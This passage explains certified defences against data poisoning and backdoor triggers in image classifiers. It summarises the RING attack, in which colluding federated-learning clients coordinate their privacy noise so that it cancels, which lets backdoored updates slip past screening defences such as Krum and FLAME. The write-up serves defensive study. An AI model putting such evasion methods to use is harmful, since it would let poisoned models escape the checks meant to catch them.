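The experiments fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, with noise three times the clipping length and batches of about 128 images. The paper notes that in settings like these, the random batches behave almost like plain Gaussian noise, so we can estimate how much poisoning a prediction tolerates. After eight passes over the data, a prediction with p_A = 0.99 tolerates roughly 50 added or removed images on either dataset, and one with p_A = 0.90 tolerates fewer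 than 30.

A unanimous vote of 100 separately trained models also certifies a prediction against 50 such changes, without repeated training on the full dataset. Fifty images are at most 0.1% of either dataset, far less than the 5% that each of 20 equal clients would hold.

### Adding noise at test time

Privacy profiles also make it possible to combine noise in training with noise on the test input, which is necessary for robustness to poisoning and a trigger together. Suppose the server trains a model with noise and then adds noise to the test image. If an attack makes a particular model twice as likely and a particular noisy image three times as likely, it makes the pair six times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios, called privacy losses, add up.

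The certificate depends on the distribution of the total privacy loss. This distribution has a simple formula when all the noise is Gaussian, but usually not when random batches, training noise and noise on the test image are combined. The paper therefore combines the distributions numerically, using privacy accounting software. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use private gradient descent and add Gaussian noise to the test image.

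For Deep Partition Aggregation with a noisy input, the bound described earlier is simple enough to calculate by hand. With N separate groups of clients and k malicious clients, the leading label's share of the votes after the attack is at least

(1 − k/N) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − k/N)) − ρ/σ),

where p is its share before the attack, ρ is the length of the trigger, σ is the noise on the picture and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. Suppose there are 20 groups, p is 0.95 and the trigger is as long as σ. With five malicious clients, the leading label keeps at least 52%, so the prediction is safe. With six, the bound falls to 48%. Without a trigger, the same prediction would tolerate eight.

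### A backdoor hidden by privacy noise

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoor attacks on federated learning where clients add the privacy noise themselves. The experiments used 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round, six of them malicious. The server also used one of six defences that screen for suspicious updates, including Krum and FLAME.

Attackers who skipped the noise could plant a strong backdoor, but their updates often stood out. Adding the required noise made their updates harder for the defences to tell from honest ones, but it weakened the backdoor. Li and colleagues then designed an attack, RING, in which malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks properly protected, but the attackers' noise largely cancels when the server combines the updates.

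RING succeeded on 90.3% of triggered inputs on average across the six defences and four datasets, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added noise as required and 51.9% for those who skipped it. Honest clients' noise can help the attackers hide. On MNIST, RING almost always succeeded against Krum, FLAME and FreqFed (another filter) at ε = 5, but mostly failed against them at ε = 10, where there was less noise to imitate.

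These results are consistent with the certificates. RING's attackers do not add the required noise, so the record-level proof does not apply to them. The attack also poisons far more records than the certificate covers. Most experiments used ε = 5 for MNIST and the text data and ε = 20 for the two CIFAR datasets. With δ = 10⁻⁵, Xie and colleagues' formula certifies at most one poisoned record at ε = 5 and none at ε = 20. On MNIST, six malicious clients with average amounts of data would hold about 1,500 poisoned images.

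Attackers who added the required noise still succeeded on 77% of triggered MNIST images at ε = 1 with no other defence, while the formula covers at most six poisoned records. A full privacy profile would raise that limit somewhat, but it would stay far below 1,500 records. The certificates are therefore correct but too small to cover attacks of this size.

If the server clipped the updates and added the noise itself, attackers could not cancel the noise. To certify the earlier prediction, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, against 24 malicious clients out of 120, the server would need a client-level ε of about 0.06. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy on clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images had already collapsed at a record-level ε of 0.5.
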